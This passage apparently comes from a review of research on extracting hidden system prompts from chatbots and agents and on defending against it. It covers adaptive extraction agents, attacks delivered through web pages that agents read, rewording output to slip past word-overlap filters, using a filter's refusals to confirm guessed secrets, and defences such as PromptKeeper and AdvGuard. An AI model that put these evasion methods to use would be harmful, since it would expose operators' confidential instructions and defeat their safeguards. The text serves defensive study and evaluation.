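Here *r*ₛ is the strategy's average success so far, *n*ₛ is how often the agent has tried it, *N* is the total number of attempts, and *c* sets how much the agent explores. Suppose *c* is 1 and the agent has made ten attempts. One strategy worked in four of eight attempts, and another failed in the other two. The first scores 0.50 + 0.54 = 1.04 and the second scores 0 + 1.07 = 1.07, so the agent tries the second again.

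The formula gives any untried strategy an infinite score. An agent with no records and a budget of 15 attempts would therefore never use the same strategy twice. It can benefit from the formula on a new target only if it has records from earlier targets.

The researchers tested how much it helps to choose strategies well, using Claude Sonnet 4 and a system prompt they already knew. They scored the best reply by its cosine similarity to that prompt. An agent that made plain requests scored 0.80 whether it had three, five or ten attempts. JustAsk scored only 0.756 with three attempts, but 0.867 with five and 0.889 with ten. Choosing strategies at random also reached 0.867, but took ten attempts. These scores somewhat overstate what an attacker could achieve, because an attacker without the original prompt couldn't be sure of picking the best reply.

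### What agreement between attempts can establish

In the main test, the researchers questioned 41 models through OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many companies' models. They didn't have the original system prompts for most of these models, so they judged the results by how well their attempts agreed. They counted a model as a success if the average of two agreement scores, one across repeats of the same strategy and one across different strategies, was at least 0.7.

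All 41 models passed, but only 73 percent would have passed with a threshold of 0.8, and 46 percent with a threshold of 0.85. A single message inviting the model to describe itself was enough for 33 of the models, while the other eight needed longer conversations.

But most of these successes recovered little detail. By the researchers' own grading, only Grok quoted its actual prompt. Another 29 percent of the models gave detailed rules and priorities. The other 68 percent gave a basic identity and general principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, which a model could also have learned in training. Developers who use a model through an API normally write the system prompt themselves, so some of the 41 models may have had no hidden prompt to extract.

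Step3, one of the 11 models that named the wrong developer, shows how weak the test can be. It named three different developers across five strategies, and only one of the five answers was right. Its average agreement was still 0.77, well above the threshold.

The researchers defend the method with a test on known prompts, in which agreement correlated at 0.94 with similarity to the original prompt over long conversations. But if both scores rise as a conversation goes on, they will correlate strongly even when agreement is a poor guide to which extraction is accurate.

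Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, allows a better check because its source code leaked in March 2026, after JustAsk had extracted the prompts of its main agent and four helpers in January. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the extracted prompts with the leaked code on their project page, *System Prompt Open*, and reported 85 to 95 percent accuracy. One extraction missed only one command from a list of forbidden ones, but another missed two whole sections and about 40 percent of the detailed rules on code style. Those omissions are hard to reconcile with 85 percent accuracy, unless the figure measures only how much of the extracted text was right.

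### Five production assistants

The researchers then gave JustAsk 15 attempts at each of five assistants. Four are command-line tools for programmers and the fifth, Perplexity Sonar, is a search assistant. They compared JustAsk with PLeak, output2prompt and Raccoon, a fixed catalogue of handwritten requests. The table gives the similarity scores.

| Assistant | Prompt in public source code | JustAsk | Raccoon | PLeak | output2prompt |
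|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Yes | 0.872 | 0.919 | 0.856 | 0.573 |
| Codex CLI | Yes | 0.671 | 0.589 | 0.372 | 0.310 |
| Cursor Agent CLI | No | 0.621 | 0.618 | 0.440 | 0.347 |
| Perplexity Sonar | No | 0.680 | 0.450 | 0.429 | 0.423 |
| Copilot CLI | No | 0.669 | 0.455 | 0.416 | 0.445 |
| Average | | 0.703 | 0.606 | 0.503 | 0.420 |

*Just Ask* labels all of these scores as similarity to the true prompt, but it identifies a true prompt only for Gemini CLI and Codex CLI. It names no reference text for the three closed assistants, so their scores may measure similarity to a leaked copy or to other extractions.

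JustAsk's lead depends heavily on those three closed assistants, where it averages 0.657 and Raccoon averages 0.508. The two methods nearly tie on the two assistants with public prompts, with averages of 0.772 for JustAsk and 0.754 for Raccoon.

Raccoon also outscored JustAsk in a controlled test with a known prompt of 1,168 tokens, averaging 0.84 to JustAsk's 0.76 over three attempts on each of four models. JustAsk did better only on GPT-4o, the hardest of the four, where it scored 0.727 to Raccoon's 0.701. However, JustAsk's scores varied much less between models, while Raccoon's fell from 0.950 on DeepSeek V3 to 0.701 on GPT-4o. Adapting to the target seems most useful when a fixed list of requests begins to fail. JustAsk can also add Raccoon's requests to its strategies, which raised its average on the five assistants to 0.724.

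### Long prompts and hidden output

Li and colleagues describe what a user sees with the formula

*y* = *f*(LLM(*x* | θ)),

where *x* is the user's query, θ is the system prompt and *f* is whatever the service does to the model's output before the user sees it. In a simple chatbot, *f* changes nothing. In an agent it discards a great deal. An agent that operates a phone, for example, may produce a page of reasoning and then tap one button, and its user sees only the tap.

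A model's hidden reasoning can contain much better fragments of the system prompt than its answer does. If a customer asks Robin, the camping shop's assistant, for 20 percent off, the reasoning might quote the rules about 15 percent and about staying cheerful, while the customer reads only a friendly refusal. This may be why Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments needed so many fewer queries when the reasoning was visible.

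Li and colleagues told a model to write its reasoning, its record of tool use and its final answer in separate parts, then used a script to delete everything but the answer. Direct requests for the system prompt then recovered less of it, and the drop was clearest in measures that compare meaning sentence by sentence.

They also tested the effect of longer prompts with 150 prompts in five levels.

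| Level | Typical length in tokens | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | A persona |
| 2 | 250 | A persona, plus output formats or tools |
| 3 | 500 | A persona, formats, tools and multi-step logic |
| 4 | 600 | The same, plus defences against extraction |
| 5 | Over 4,000 | Real prompts from commercial products |

GPT-4o wrote the prompts for the lower levels. The real prompts came from public collections, including Ásgeir Thor Johnson's archive. Li and colleagues installed the text themselves and knew exactly what an attack had to recover, so it doesn't matter here whether those files are genuine.

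Direct requests did worse at each higher level on all five fidelity measures. The test shows that realistic prompts are harder to extract, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length, because level 4 is barely longer than level 3 but adds defences, and level 5 replaces synthetic prompts with real ones, some of which also contain defences.

### Problems with measuring word overlap

Li and colleagues use a small example to show how scores based on shared words can reward the wrong reconstruction. The original prompt tells an agent to open the user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. One reconstruction copies the sentence but tells the agent to refuse each of these tasks. The other gives the right instruction in different words and a different layout.

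| Reconstruction | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same words, opposite meaning | 59 | 84 | 94 | 97 |
| Different words, same meaning | 3 | 27 | 25 | 87 |

METEOR is another score from machine translation. BERTScore compares the embeddings of individual tokens, so it should give credit for synonyms, yet it also gives a higher score to the version that would make the agent useless. In a prompt of several thousand tokens, common phrases such as "you are" and "please" can raise such scores even if the reconstruction contains none of the important rules.

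Li and colleagues therefore rely more on the similarity of whole texts, which they calculate from sentence embeddings, and add a measure called structural keyword matching. A language model lists the key terms in the original prompt, such as the assistant's role, the names of its tools and the limits on its behaviour. The score is the percentage of these terms that appear in the reconstruction.

The keyword score has a flaw too, because it doesn't penalise invented material. In one example, ExtraHerO reconstructed the prompt of a warehouse inventory assistant. It recovered the assistant's three tools and the rule that it should forecast demand when stock falls below ten units. The reconstruction scored 100 percent on keywords even though it added duties that the original never mentions, such as regulatory compliance and checking that suppliers are reliable.

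For the same assistant, another method recovered little more than an empty report form, with no trace of the stock rule. Its output scored 83 for sentence similarity, while ExtraHerO's much fuller version scored 85. The keyword measure separated the two far better, with 43 percent for the other method and 100 percent for ExtraHerO. But this measure might fail on the calendar example, since a prompt that forbids opening the calendar still contains the word "calendar".

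### Rebuilding a prompt section by section

ExtraHerO starts with a blank template of a typical agent's system prompt, with places for the role, task, input and output formats, workflow, tools and any constraints. One language model writes a question and sends it to the target. A second model uses the reply to update the draft prompt, then describes in words what is still missing. The first model turns that description into the next question.

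After roughly drafting the whole prompt, ExtraHerO splits the draft into sections and repeats the process for each, now basing its questions on what it has already recovered. If the draft mentions a tool for checking stock, for instance, the next questions can be about that tool. Li and colleagues argue that models tend to stay consistent with the conversation so far, so they are more likely to answer a question that fits what they have already said. Similarly, the codename Sydney helped Liu obtain more of Bing Chat's rules.

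A third model decides when to stop. It tracks how many new tokens each round adds and how similar each description of the missing material is to the previous one. If a draft has 200 different tokens and the next version adds ten, the gain is 5 percent. The search ends when the descriptions have stopped changing much and every recent round has gained less than 15 percent. If the descriptions have stopped changing much but the draft keeps growing quickly, ExtraHerO treats this as a sign that the target is inventing text and starts again with a different approach.

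That second rule seems risky because a target that truthfully lists 30 tools, a few at a time, would also add a lot of text while the description of what was missing stayed much the same.

Li and colleagues tested the parts of the system separately. Direct requests recovered about 1 percent of the keywords. Updating the question after each reply raised this to 17.1 percent, which was most of the total improvement. Splitting the prompt into sections then lowered it to 13.6 percent, apparently because the search got stuck on details within one section. Adding the rules for stopping and restarting brought the full system to 21.5 percent, so working by sections helped only when combined with these rules.

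### Results on GPT-4o and six agents

The next table shows results for all 150 prompts on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. RTS exploits a model's tendency to continue a text, and T-GPS repeatedly revises a draft prompt to match the target's output. PRSA is the guess-and-test system mentioned earlier.

| Method | BLEU | Sentence similarity | Keywords recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExtraHerO | 5.0 | 75.1 | 30.9% |
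| RTS | 11.3 | 60.9 | 20.0% |
| Direct requests | 11.3 | 49.8 | 16.5% |
| T-GPS | 1.2 | 58.5 | 10.4% |
| PRSA | 0.7 | 62.6 | 4.8% |
| output2prompt | 0.2 | 41.0 | 0.3% |

ExtraHerO scores highest on similarity and keywords but still misses more than two-thirds of the keywords on average. Its results also vary widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Direct requests and RTS have the highest BLEU scores, probably because they sometimes obtain real quotations, whereas ExtraHerO mostly paraphrases.

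To measure functional similarity, Li and colleagues asked chatbots with the original and reconstructed prompts the same ten general questions, such as how they would approach a task. ExtraHerO improved on the older methods by only 2.3 percent. None of the questions were specific to one product, so a copy of Robin could answer all ten well without knowing about the discount limit.

The six agents operate phones, websites or desktop computers. The attacker controls a web page that the agent visits, rather than being the agent's user. The page displays a question, and the agent reads it from the screen and types its answer into a text box. If the agent refuses or ends the task, the attacker starts a new session and continues the search. This is one of the few experiments that carry an extraction across sessions, though Li and colleagues don't measure how much the additional sessions contribute.

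An agent that can type whole sentences into a text box can disclose its prompt almost as easily as a chatbot can. Li and colleagues' formula describes a different case, an agent whose output loses most of its information. The experiment doesn't show that anyone could reconstruct a prompt from taps and clicks alone.

ExtraHerO recovered 77 percent of the keywords from MobileAgent, between 17 and 35 percent from four other agents, and 4 percent from SeeAct. Li and colleagues attribute the low figure for SeeAct to its very wordy tool descriptions. SeeAct's sentence similarity was still 78, so that measure can be high even when nearly every keyword is missing. The older methods recovered no keywords in 24 of 30 tests. One of them, PRSA, has identical scores on all six measures for MobileAgent and SeeAct, probably because of a copying error, since the two agents have different prompts.

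Li and colleagues also used the agents for a more demanding test of function than the ten general questions. They gave the reconstructed prompts to copies of the agents and compared the copies' actions with the originals' on website tasks. Copies given the older methods' prompts described the tasks in similar terms to the originals but mostly did not choose the same actions. Only copies given ExtraHerO's prompts matched a substantial share of the originals' actions, presumably because an agent needs the right tool names to act at all.

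### Using a recovered prompt in a later attack

Li and colleagues' other new measure, adversarial utility, is how much a recovered prompt raises the success rate of a later attack. In the chatbot test, the attacker then tried to make GPT-4o print a harmless phrase instead of its normal reply. This worked in 13 percent of cases without a recovered prompt and in 77 percent with one recovered by ExtraHerO, an increase of 63 percentage points.

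When Li and colleagues added a recovered prompt to an attack, they also changed the attack's wording from a blunt order to a more natural request, so the comparison isn't fair. Attacks succeeded 41 percent of the time with output2prompt's reconstructions, which recovered only 0.3 percent of the keywords, and 54 percent of the time with the results of direct requests, which were often just an offer of help. Much of the increase may therefore come from the new wording. Testing the same wording with an unrelated prompt would show how much the recovered text adds.

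The differences between methods are more informative, since all of them used the new wording. Attacks with ExtraHerO's prompts had a success rate 36 points higher than those with output2prompt's, so better reconstructions seem to help. But T-GPS came within six points of ExtraHerO with a third as many keywords.

### Telling the model not to disclose its prompt

An operator can add a line to the system prompt telling the model not to reveal the prompt. *Just Ask* tested this on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. A one-sentence request not to share the configuration lowered average similarity from 0.719 to 0.676, or by 6 percent, though similarity rose slightly for Claude. A much longer instruction, which described the known types of attack and told the model how to respond, lowered the average to 0.587, or by 18.4 percent. These percentages describe similarity and don't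 show how many fewer prompts leaked.

The researchers conclude that substantial information still leaks, because similarity stayed above 0.5 for every model. However, they based each test prompt on what the same model had revealed about itself in the earlier experiment. A typical prompt names the developer and lists principles such as safety and honesty. A model could describe itself in those terms without disclosing anything from the prompt, so the remaining 0.587 can't all count as leakage. The researchers didn't measure how high such a description would score.

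They had also tried placing secrets such as passwords in the prompts, but dropped the idea partly because the secrets proved impractical to extract. Serpa and colleagues' agent did extract secret codes from many models, but it had human guidance and sought only those codes, whereas JustAsk seeks a general account of the instructions.

Li and colleagues tested a short instruction to ignore any request for the prompt or configuration.

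| Method | Keywords, before and after | Sentence similarity, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ExtraHerO | 49.9% → 14.6% | 81.4 → 72.6 |
| RTS | 24.9% → 14.8% | 62.5 → 47.4 |
| T-GPS | 19.8% → 12.8% | 63.7 → 63.7 |
| Direct requests | 13.4% → 2.7% | 54.1 → 49.4 |
| PRSA | 5.4% → 7.4% | 58.4 → 61.0 |
| output2prompt | 1.1% → 1.8% | 42.4 → 43.2 |

Four methods recovered far fewer keywords, and ExtraHerO lost its lead on that measure. PRSA and output2prompt did slightly better than before. Both work from a chatbot's descriptions of itself, which the instruction doesn't forbid, but they had recovered so little before that the small gains may be chance. ExtraHerO's starting score of 49.9 percent is well above its 30.9 percent on the full set of 150 prompts, so this test probably used easier prompts.

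The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A short instruction reduced whole-text similarity by 6 percent for JustAsk and 11 percent for ExtraHerO. The larger fall, 71 percent for ExtraHerO, was in keywords, which *Just Ask* didn't measure. Both results make sense if the instruction protects names, limits and tool details much better than it protects the gist. A user might still learn that Robin is a cheerful guide who sells camping gear but have more trouble getting the 15 percent limit.

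That is a useful result for one added sentence, though it probably overstates the protection against a determined attacker. Li and colleagues point out that none of the attacks they tested was designed to get around a defence. JustAsk has some chance of doing so because it can switch strategies, and it was tested on models newer than GPT-4o. No one has yet tested JustAsk with the keyword measure. Such a test would show whether an adaptive attacker can recover the details that the instruction appears to protect.

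## Output filtering

An output filter is a separate program that checks each reply before the user sees it, and blocks or replaces any reply that appears to disclose the system prompt. Unlike an instruction to keep the prompt secret, it doesn't rely on the model's obedience. The simplest filters search replies for text from the prompt. PromptKeeper, a more elaborate filter, uses the model's token probabilities to estimate whether a reply reveals too much about the prompt. Both are stateless, meaning they check each reply without taking into account what earlier replies revealed.

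### Matching runs of words

A typical word-overlap filter blocks any reply that shares five consecutive words with the system prompt:

1. Before the service opens, the program lists every run of five words in the prompt, ignoring capitals and punctuation.
2. When the model produces a reply, the program lists the reply's five-word runs in the same way.
3. If any run is on both lists, the service withholds the reply.

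The prompt for Robin, the camping shop's assistant, includes the rule "Never offer more than 15 percent off", which contains three runs of five consecutive words. If Robin tells a customer "I can't go more than 15 percent off", the filter blocks the reply because its last five words match one of those runs. "The most I can take off is 15 percent" reveals the same limit but passes, because it shares only two consecutive words with the rule. The staff code word, "juniper", would also pass because it is a single word. The operator could ban that word separately, but banning the number 15 would block many harmless replies about prices and sizes.

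Shorter runs catch more leaks but also more stock phrases. Even with runs of five, the filter can block a correct answer if the prompt contains text that customers are supposed to hear. If Robin's prompt includes the shop's returns policy word for word, the filter will stop Robin from quoting it.

### What got past the word filters

Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that returned an empty reply whenever it found a five-word match with the prompt. Their original attack, which chose the most believable of many replies, then failed completely on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and one version of Vicuna. They also tested an attack that extracted the prompt in altered form, which can escape a word-for-word match. The table gives the average share of prompts recovered across their three collections, using their looser 90 percent test.

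| Model | Original attack, no filter | Modified attack, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 67.9% | 0.1% |
| Vicuna-33B | 93.5% | 35.2% |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 95.2% | 72.3% |

The researchers conclude that filters will become less effective as models get better at following instructions. Three models from different families are weak evidence for a trend, but the explanation is plausible because the modified attack needs a model that can alter a text without losing its content. They also infer that Bing Chat had an output filter in 2023, because a request for its prompt failed in English but one that asked for altered text succeeded.

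Hui and colleagues tested a milder filter on the 50 Poe applications they had attacked with PLeak. The filter deletes any sentence that exactly matches one in the system prompt and returns the rest of the reply. They matched whole sentences because ordinary replies share many individual words with a prompt by chance. The filter reduced PLeak's exact recoveries from 34 to 15 and those of the four older methods to zero. PLeak did better because it has the application output the text in an altered form and then reverses the alteration.

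In a later test on four other models, Nayan and colleagues found that a filter of this kind cut PLeak's rate of exact recovery from 73–95 percent to 1–11 percent. LeakAgent, an attacking agent trained by trial and error, still recovered up to 19 percent of prompts exactly. Much of the prompts' meaning also survived the deletion of sentences. On Qwen2.5, PLeak's reconstructions had an average similarity of 0.61 to the original prompts, compared with 0.99 without the filter.

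### PromptKeeper's statistical test

Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, check for leakage without comparing wording. They point out that a service can guarantee perfect secrecy only by withholding the prompt from the model, which would make the prompt useless. So they use replies written without the prompt as a reference for zero leakage, and test whether a new reply looks more like those or more like replies that disclose the prompt.

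The test needs one number for each reply, its average log-probability:

*M* = (1/*n*) × Σ log Pr[*r*ᵢ | *p*, *q*, *r*₁, …, *r*ᵢ₋₁].

Here *p* is the system prompt, *q* is the user's query, and *r*₁ to *r*ₙ are the reply's tokens. *M* is close to zero when the model assigns every token a high probability. Copying tends to raise *M* toward zero, because once a model starts repeating a text in its context, it can predict each next token with near certainty.

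The operator prepares the test separately for each system prompt. One batch of sample replies comes from the model without the prompt, and another from the model with the prompt, answering requests that make it disclose the text. The operator fits a bell curve to the scores of each batch. For a new reply *r*, PromptKeeper then calculates the ratio

Λ(*r*) = *g*_leak(*M*) / *g*_zero(*M*),

where *g*_leak and *g*_zero are the heights of the two curves at that reply's score. If Λ falls below a cut-off *c*, the service sends the reply. Otherwise it treats the reply as a leak. The model computes the probabilities anyway while writing, so the check adds almost no work.

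The cut-off depends on α, the share of leaking replies that the operator is willing to miss. Jiang and colleagues normally set α at 5 percent. They call a missed leak a "false positive", the reverse of the usual meaning, because their starting hypothesis is that the reply leaks.

As an illustration, suppose leaking replies have an average *M* of −0.3 and replies without the prompt an average of −0.9, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. Catching more leaks then means flagging more harmless replies:

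| Leaks missed (α) | Replies flagged as leaks if *M* is above | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.77 | 25% |
| 5% | −0.63 | 9% |
| 50% | −0.30 | 0.1% |

Real replies are harder to sort than this suggests. The sample leaks all come from requests for the whole prompt, but an ordinary answer from Robin reflects the prompt a little without quoting it. Such an answer may score between the two curves, and the 5 percent figure doesn't measure how often the test will catch it.

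The method also requires token probabilities. An operator who runs an open model has them, but many commercial APIs don't provide them in full. If the system prompt changes with each query, the operator has to repeat the preparation every time, although an operator who switches between a few fixed templates can prepare each one in advance.

### Why a refusal gives something away

If a filter responds to a detected leak by sending a refusal or nothing at all, the user learns that the withheld reply resembled the prompt. Similarly, a database auditor's refusal to answer a query can reveal the salaries the auditor is meant to protect.

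Suppose a chatbot named Robin has the rule "never offer more than 15 percent" in its system prompt, and a filter blocks any reply that shares five consecutive words with the prompt. A customer can test guesses at the limit by getting Robin to repeat them. The filter allows "never offer more than 16 percent" because only four consecutive words match, but it blocks the same sentence with 15. The blocked reply reveals the limit to the customer, even though the filter worked as designed.

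Jiang and colleagues tested an email assistant whose hidden prompt set a limit of 100 words. They asked it to repeat sentences that gave the limit as various numbers between 20 and 200. When the service withheld suspected leaks, it returned nothing for guesses near 100 and repeated the others, for every value of α they tried.

When PromptKeeper detects a leak, it generates a new reply with a dummy system prompt. The dummy has the same length and language as the real prompt but contains only general instructions that the model would follow anyway. The researchers had the model draft the dummy and adjusted its length by hand. With the dummy in place, the email assistant repeated every guess, including the right one, so the user could no longer tell which was correct.

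The replacement is less convincing when the real prompt gives the model a strong personality. If Robin suddenly stops sounding like a mountain guide, a careful user may suspect that the filter has replaced a reply. Generating a second reply takes time, so the delay could be another clue unless the service hides it.

Some services show a reply word by word as the model writes it. Jiang and colleagues propose testing the unfinished text repeatedly and switching to the dummy prompt as soon as the test detects a leak. The user would keep any text already shown.

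### How well PromptKeeper protects a prompt

The researchers tested PromptKeeper on two small open models, Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using 79 real prompts from the GPT Store. They made 16 different requests for each prompt and also ran output2prompt, which infers a prompt from a chatbot's descriptions of itself. The table gives average BLEU scores. Its last column gives the same attacks' scores when the model had no system prompt, so those scores can't come from a leak.

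| Attack and model | No defence | PromptKeeper | No system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for the prompt, Llama | 31.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Requests for the prompt, Mistral | 30.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| output2prompt, Llama | 5.4 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| output2prompt, Mistral | 8.0 | 5.3 | 1.8 |

PromptKeeper stopped nearly all the leakage from direct requests. A filter that instead flagged replies by their cosine similarity to the prompt still allowed leakage with BLEU scores of 8.1 on Llama and 9.8 on Mistral. That filter's embedding model was trained mainly on English, so it could miss a prompt disclosed in another language. PromptKeeper also did well in tests by Nayan and colleagues, where the PLeak and LeakAgent attacks each had an exact recovery rate of at most 1 percent.

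However, these averages could hide a few serious leaks. An attacker needs only one good copy, but Jiang and colleagues averaged the results of all 16 requests instead of reporting the best. On Llama, one perfect copy in about 110 replies would raise the average from 0.3 to 1.2. The reported margin is also much wider with PromptKeeper (4.9 points) than with no prompt (0.5), which is consistent with most replies leaking nothing and a few leaking a lot.

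To measure usefulness, the researchers had GPT-4 write questions that a model would probably answer wrongly without the system prompt. GPT-4 then rated each answer from 1 to 10 for how well it followed the prompt. In the researchers' charts, PromptKeeper gets high ratings and leaks little, and raising α improves the ratings but slightly weakens protection.

Their published example of these questions is for an assistant that writes articles. All 16 ask for something outside its job, such as medical advice or a song, so a good rating mostly means that the assistant kept to its role. The example doesn't test whether the assistant can still explain what it does. That matters because output2prompt asks for such explanations, and PromptKeeper can hinder it only by replacing some of the answers with a general assistant's. A customer who innocently asks Robin "What can you help me with?" might then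 hear nothing about camping gear.

### Four words at a time

A filter that blocks any reply containing five consecutive words from the system prompt still allows runs of four. A 200-word prompt contains 197 four-word runs, and each run shares three words with the next. Someone who collected all 197 could often use the overlaps to rebuild the whole prompt, even if no reply broke the limit.

The runs certainly determine the text if no three-word sequence occurs twice, because each run then has only one possible successor. Repeated phrases can leave more than one answer. Suppose Robin's prompt includes these two rules:

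- When a customer asks about boots always mention the returns policy.
- When a customer asks about tents always mention the size guide.

Swapping "boots" and "tents" leaves the same set of four-word runs, because no run is long enough to contain both the product and what Robin should mention. The collector would therefore recover every word without knowing which advice belongs to which product.

Collecting the runs would be hard in practice. If each reply revealed one of the 197 runs, all equally likely, a full set would take about 1,155 replies on average. The collector would also have to recognise which runs came from the prompt, because a 100-word reply contains 97 four-word runs and perhaps none of them do. Rules that Robin seldom uses would appear rarely, and the model might paraphrase them when they did. Hui and colleagues left gradual collection for future work.

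The same problem arises however a filter measures leakage. Under the bound from Kaneko and Baldwin, a limit of 5 bits per reply doesn't rule out recovering a 1,500-bit prompt from 300 replies, although real replies would repeat some information, so an attacker would need more of them. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) notes that defences may exclude the most revealing queries but still allow a series of safer ones that each reveal little.

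PromptKeeper's α is also a per-reply limit. If 5 percent of leaking replies get through and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 64 percent after 20 attempts and 95 percent after 60.

### Can a filter stop inference?

Inference from ordinary answers is a more basic problem for filters than missed quotations. If Robin's normal answers reveal a cheerful guide who sells camping gear, a filter can hide this only by changing the answers customers want.

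Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that a filter can still hinder such inference. On Llama, output2prompt's cosine similarity was 90.9 with no defence, 85.0 with PromptKeeper and 83.0 when there was no system prompt. PromptKeeper thus removed about three-quarters of the attacker's gain from the prompt on Llama and about three-fifths on Mistral. A five-word filter would probably remove much less.

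Defenders can also argue that stopping exact copies is worthwhile even if the gist gets out. A competitor who knows that Robin is a cheerful guide still has to write and test 20 detailed rules. The filters made exact copies rarer in every test and forced attackers to use more elaborate methods. This is a good argument for an operator mainly worried about a rival copying the full text, but a poor one for an operator trying to hide the 15 percent limit, which a customer can learn from a single honest answer.

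### A record shared by all users

A stateful defence could limit total disclosure by recording everything the service has revealed about the prompt to any user and withholding any reply that would take the total past a fixed limit. Because all users would share this limit, like a common privacy budget, opening new accounts wouldn't help an attacker, and the service wouldn't need to link sessions.

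This protection would block legitimate replies to ordinary customers. Suppose Robin gives 10,000 replies a day, 1 percent of them contain a four-word run from the prompt that isn't yet on the record, and the operator allows 50 of the 197 runs to come out. Customers would use up the allowance in about half a day, even without an attack. If the rate stayed the same, the service would then have to block about 100 legitimate replies every day. An attacker could also use up the allowance on purpose to make Robin less useful to everyone else.

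A larger allowance would block fewer replies but let more of the prompt out. The record would usually overestimate the danger, since few customers save their answers and fewer still combine them. It could also underestimate the danger, because a list of word runs would miss a paraphrase such as "The most I can take off is 15 percent". Counting paraphrased disclosures would require a reliable measure of partial leakage. Jiang and colleagues knew of no such measure, so they built their test around zero leakage.

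None of these filter experiments tested a shared record. Nayan and colleagues' own detector keeps a history of queries but never examines the replies.

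## Detecting extraction across many queries

An operator can also look for extraction in users' queries. A stateful detector stores earlier queries and checks whether new ones continue a suspicious pattern. AdvGuard, which Nayan and colleagues published in 2026, does this to detect system prompt extraction. In their tests it caught most attack queries and seldom flagged ordinary ones. But it tracks only one session at a time, so the tests don't show whether it could catch someone who collects fragments over many sessions.

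### An idea from image recognition

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced the approach for services that label images. To find an image that the service labels wrongly, an attacker sends many slightly altered copies of a picture and notes which labels change. Each copy looks harmless by itself, but the copies are unusually similar to one another. The detector compares every new image with the user's earlier ones. If the 50 closest matches are too similar on average, it raises an alarm and the service cancels the account.

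The researchers measured success by how many accounts an attacker would need. A standard attack called Boundary set off an average of 288 alarms over about 15,000 queries before it succeeded, and another, NES, set off 6,377 over about 325,000. A system prompt, by contrast, can leak in a single reply, so a detector of prompt extraction may have far less repetition to find.

### How AdvGuard works

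AdvGuard checks each query before the model receives it:

1. A small language model, trained on examples of prompt extraction, rates the query from 0 to 1. AdvGuard blocks the query if the rating is above 0.8.
2. If the query passes, AdvGuard compares its embedding with those of earlier queries in the session. It links the query to the most similar one, provided that their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold.
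3. Linked queries form groups. AdvGuard adds up the similarities of all the links in a group to get the group's score.
4. Once a group has 30 queries, a statistical test checks whether its score is unusually high.
5. If it is, a graph neural network, a program that learns from patterns of connections, classifies the group as extraction or ordinary use. If the answer is extraction, AdvGuard refuses all further queries in that session.

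After a group reaches 30 queries, AdvGuard repeats steps 4 and 5 every ten queries. It keeps only the 20 highest-scoring groups in memory and clears the whole graph periodically, for example every 24 hours.

The researchers measured how similar each of 10,000 varied ordinary queries was to its second-closest neighbour. They set the similarity threshold at the 80th percentile of these measurements, so ordinary queries usually stay unlinked, while repeated rewordings of one request tend to be linked.

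AdvGuard uses neither the system prompt nor the model's replies, so its refusals can't confirm a guess about the prompt the way a word filter's refusals can. Simulatable auditing gives databases the same advantage.

### A graph of five queries

As an illustration, suppose a visitor sends five queries to Robin, the camping shop's assistant, and the threshold is 0.60.

| Query | Subject | Most similar earlier query | Similarity | Linked? |
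|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boots for wet ground | None | – | No |
| 2 | The shop's rules on discounts | 1 | 0.15 | No |
| 3 | More detail on those rules | 2 | 0.82 | Yes |
| 4 | Delivery to Norway | 1 | 0.20 | No |
| 5 | How the shop words its discount rules | 3 | 0.78 | Yes |

Queries 2, 3 and 5 form a group with a score of 0.82 + 0.78 = 1.60. The other two stay ungrouped. Query 5 may also resemble query 2, but AdvGuard keeps only the strongest link. In tests, linking each query to its three closest neighbours raised false alarms on a set of maths problems from 3.4 to 16.4 percent and roughly tripled the delay.

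A score of 1.60 from three queries would not lead to any action. But if the visitor continued until the group had 30 queries, with 29 links of 0.80 each, the score would be 23.2. Suppose the session also had four small groups that scored 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. AdvGuard uses Grubbs' test, which measures how many standard deviations the largest value lies above the mean. The result is 1.79, just over the 1.75 required for five values at AdvGuard's 1 percent significance level.

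That 1 percent is not a reliable false alarm rate. The test looks for a single outlier in data that roughly follow a bell curve, according to *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, a handbook page from the US standards agency NIST. Group scores are unlikely to follow one, because most groups are small and a few are large. When AdvGuard used this test without the neural network, it wrongly flagged 6.7 percent of ordinary queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

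### Separating extraction from ordinary editing

A customer who asks Robin to revise a packing list 30 times would also build up a high score. The graph neural network is meant to recognise such cases from how the links are arranged.

Suppose two groups each have five queries and four links of 0.80. One is a chain, in which each query after the first most resembles the one just before it. The other is a star, in which the last four queries all most resemble the first. Both groups score 3.2 despite their different shapes. To tell them apart, AdvGuard builds a second graph in which each link becomes a point, and joins two points if their links share a query. The chain becomes four points in a row with three connections, and the star becomes four points all joined to one another, with six.

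The network assigns each point the similarity of its link, then combines that value with those of neighbouring points in three rounds. It averages the results and classifies the group. Neither shape is suspicious in itself, as Nayan and colleagues acknowledge, so the network has to learn from labelled examples which patterns usually come from extraction. It never receives the words of the queries, so it could not distinguish an attack from someone's editing if both produced the same pattern of similarities.

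The network mainly reduced false alarms. On WildChat, it lowered the false alarm rate from 6.7 to 3.2 percent without missing any more attacks. On OASST1, another collection of conversations, the statistical test alone already produced no false alarms, so the network made no difference.

### Results against four attacks

The researchers mixed queries from four attacks with five sets of ordinary queries, such as maths problems and general instructions, at a stated ratio of one to nine. The attacks were PLeak, LeakAgent, the handwritten and reworded requests of Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, and PromptFuzz, which tests for prompt injection in general and was not designed to reconstruct system prompts. AdvGuard's recall, the share of attack queries it flagged, ranged from 91.14 to 100 percent, and it wrongly flagged at most 3.4 percent of ordinary queries.

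The baselines were two stateless detectors, Meta's PromptGuard 2 and Protect AI's LLM Guard. The table gives the range across the five sets of ordinary queries.

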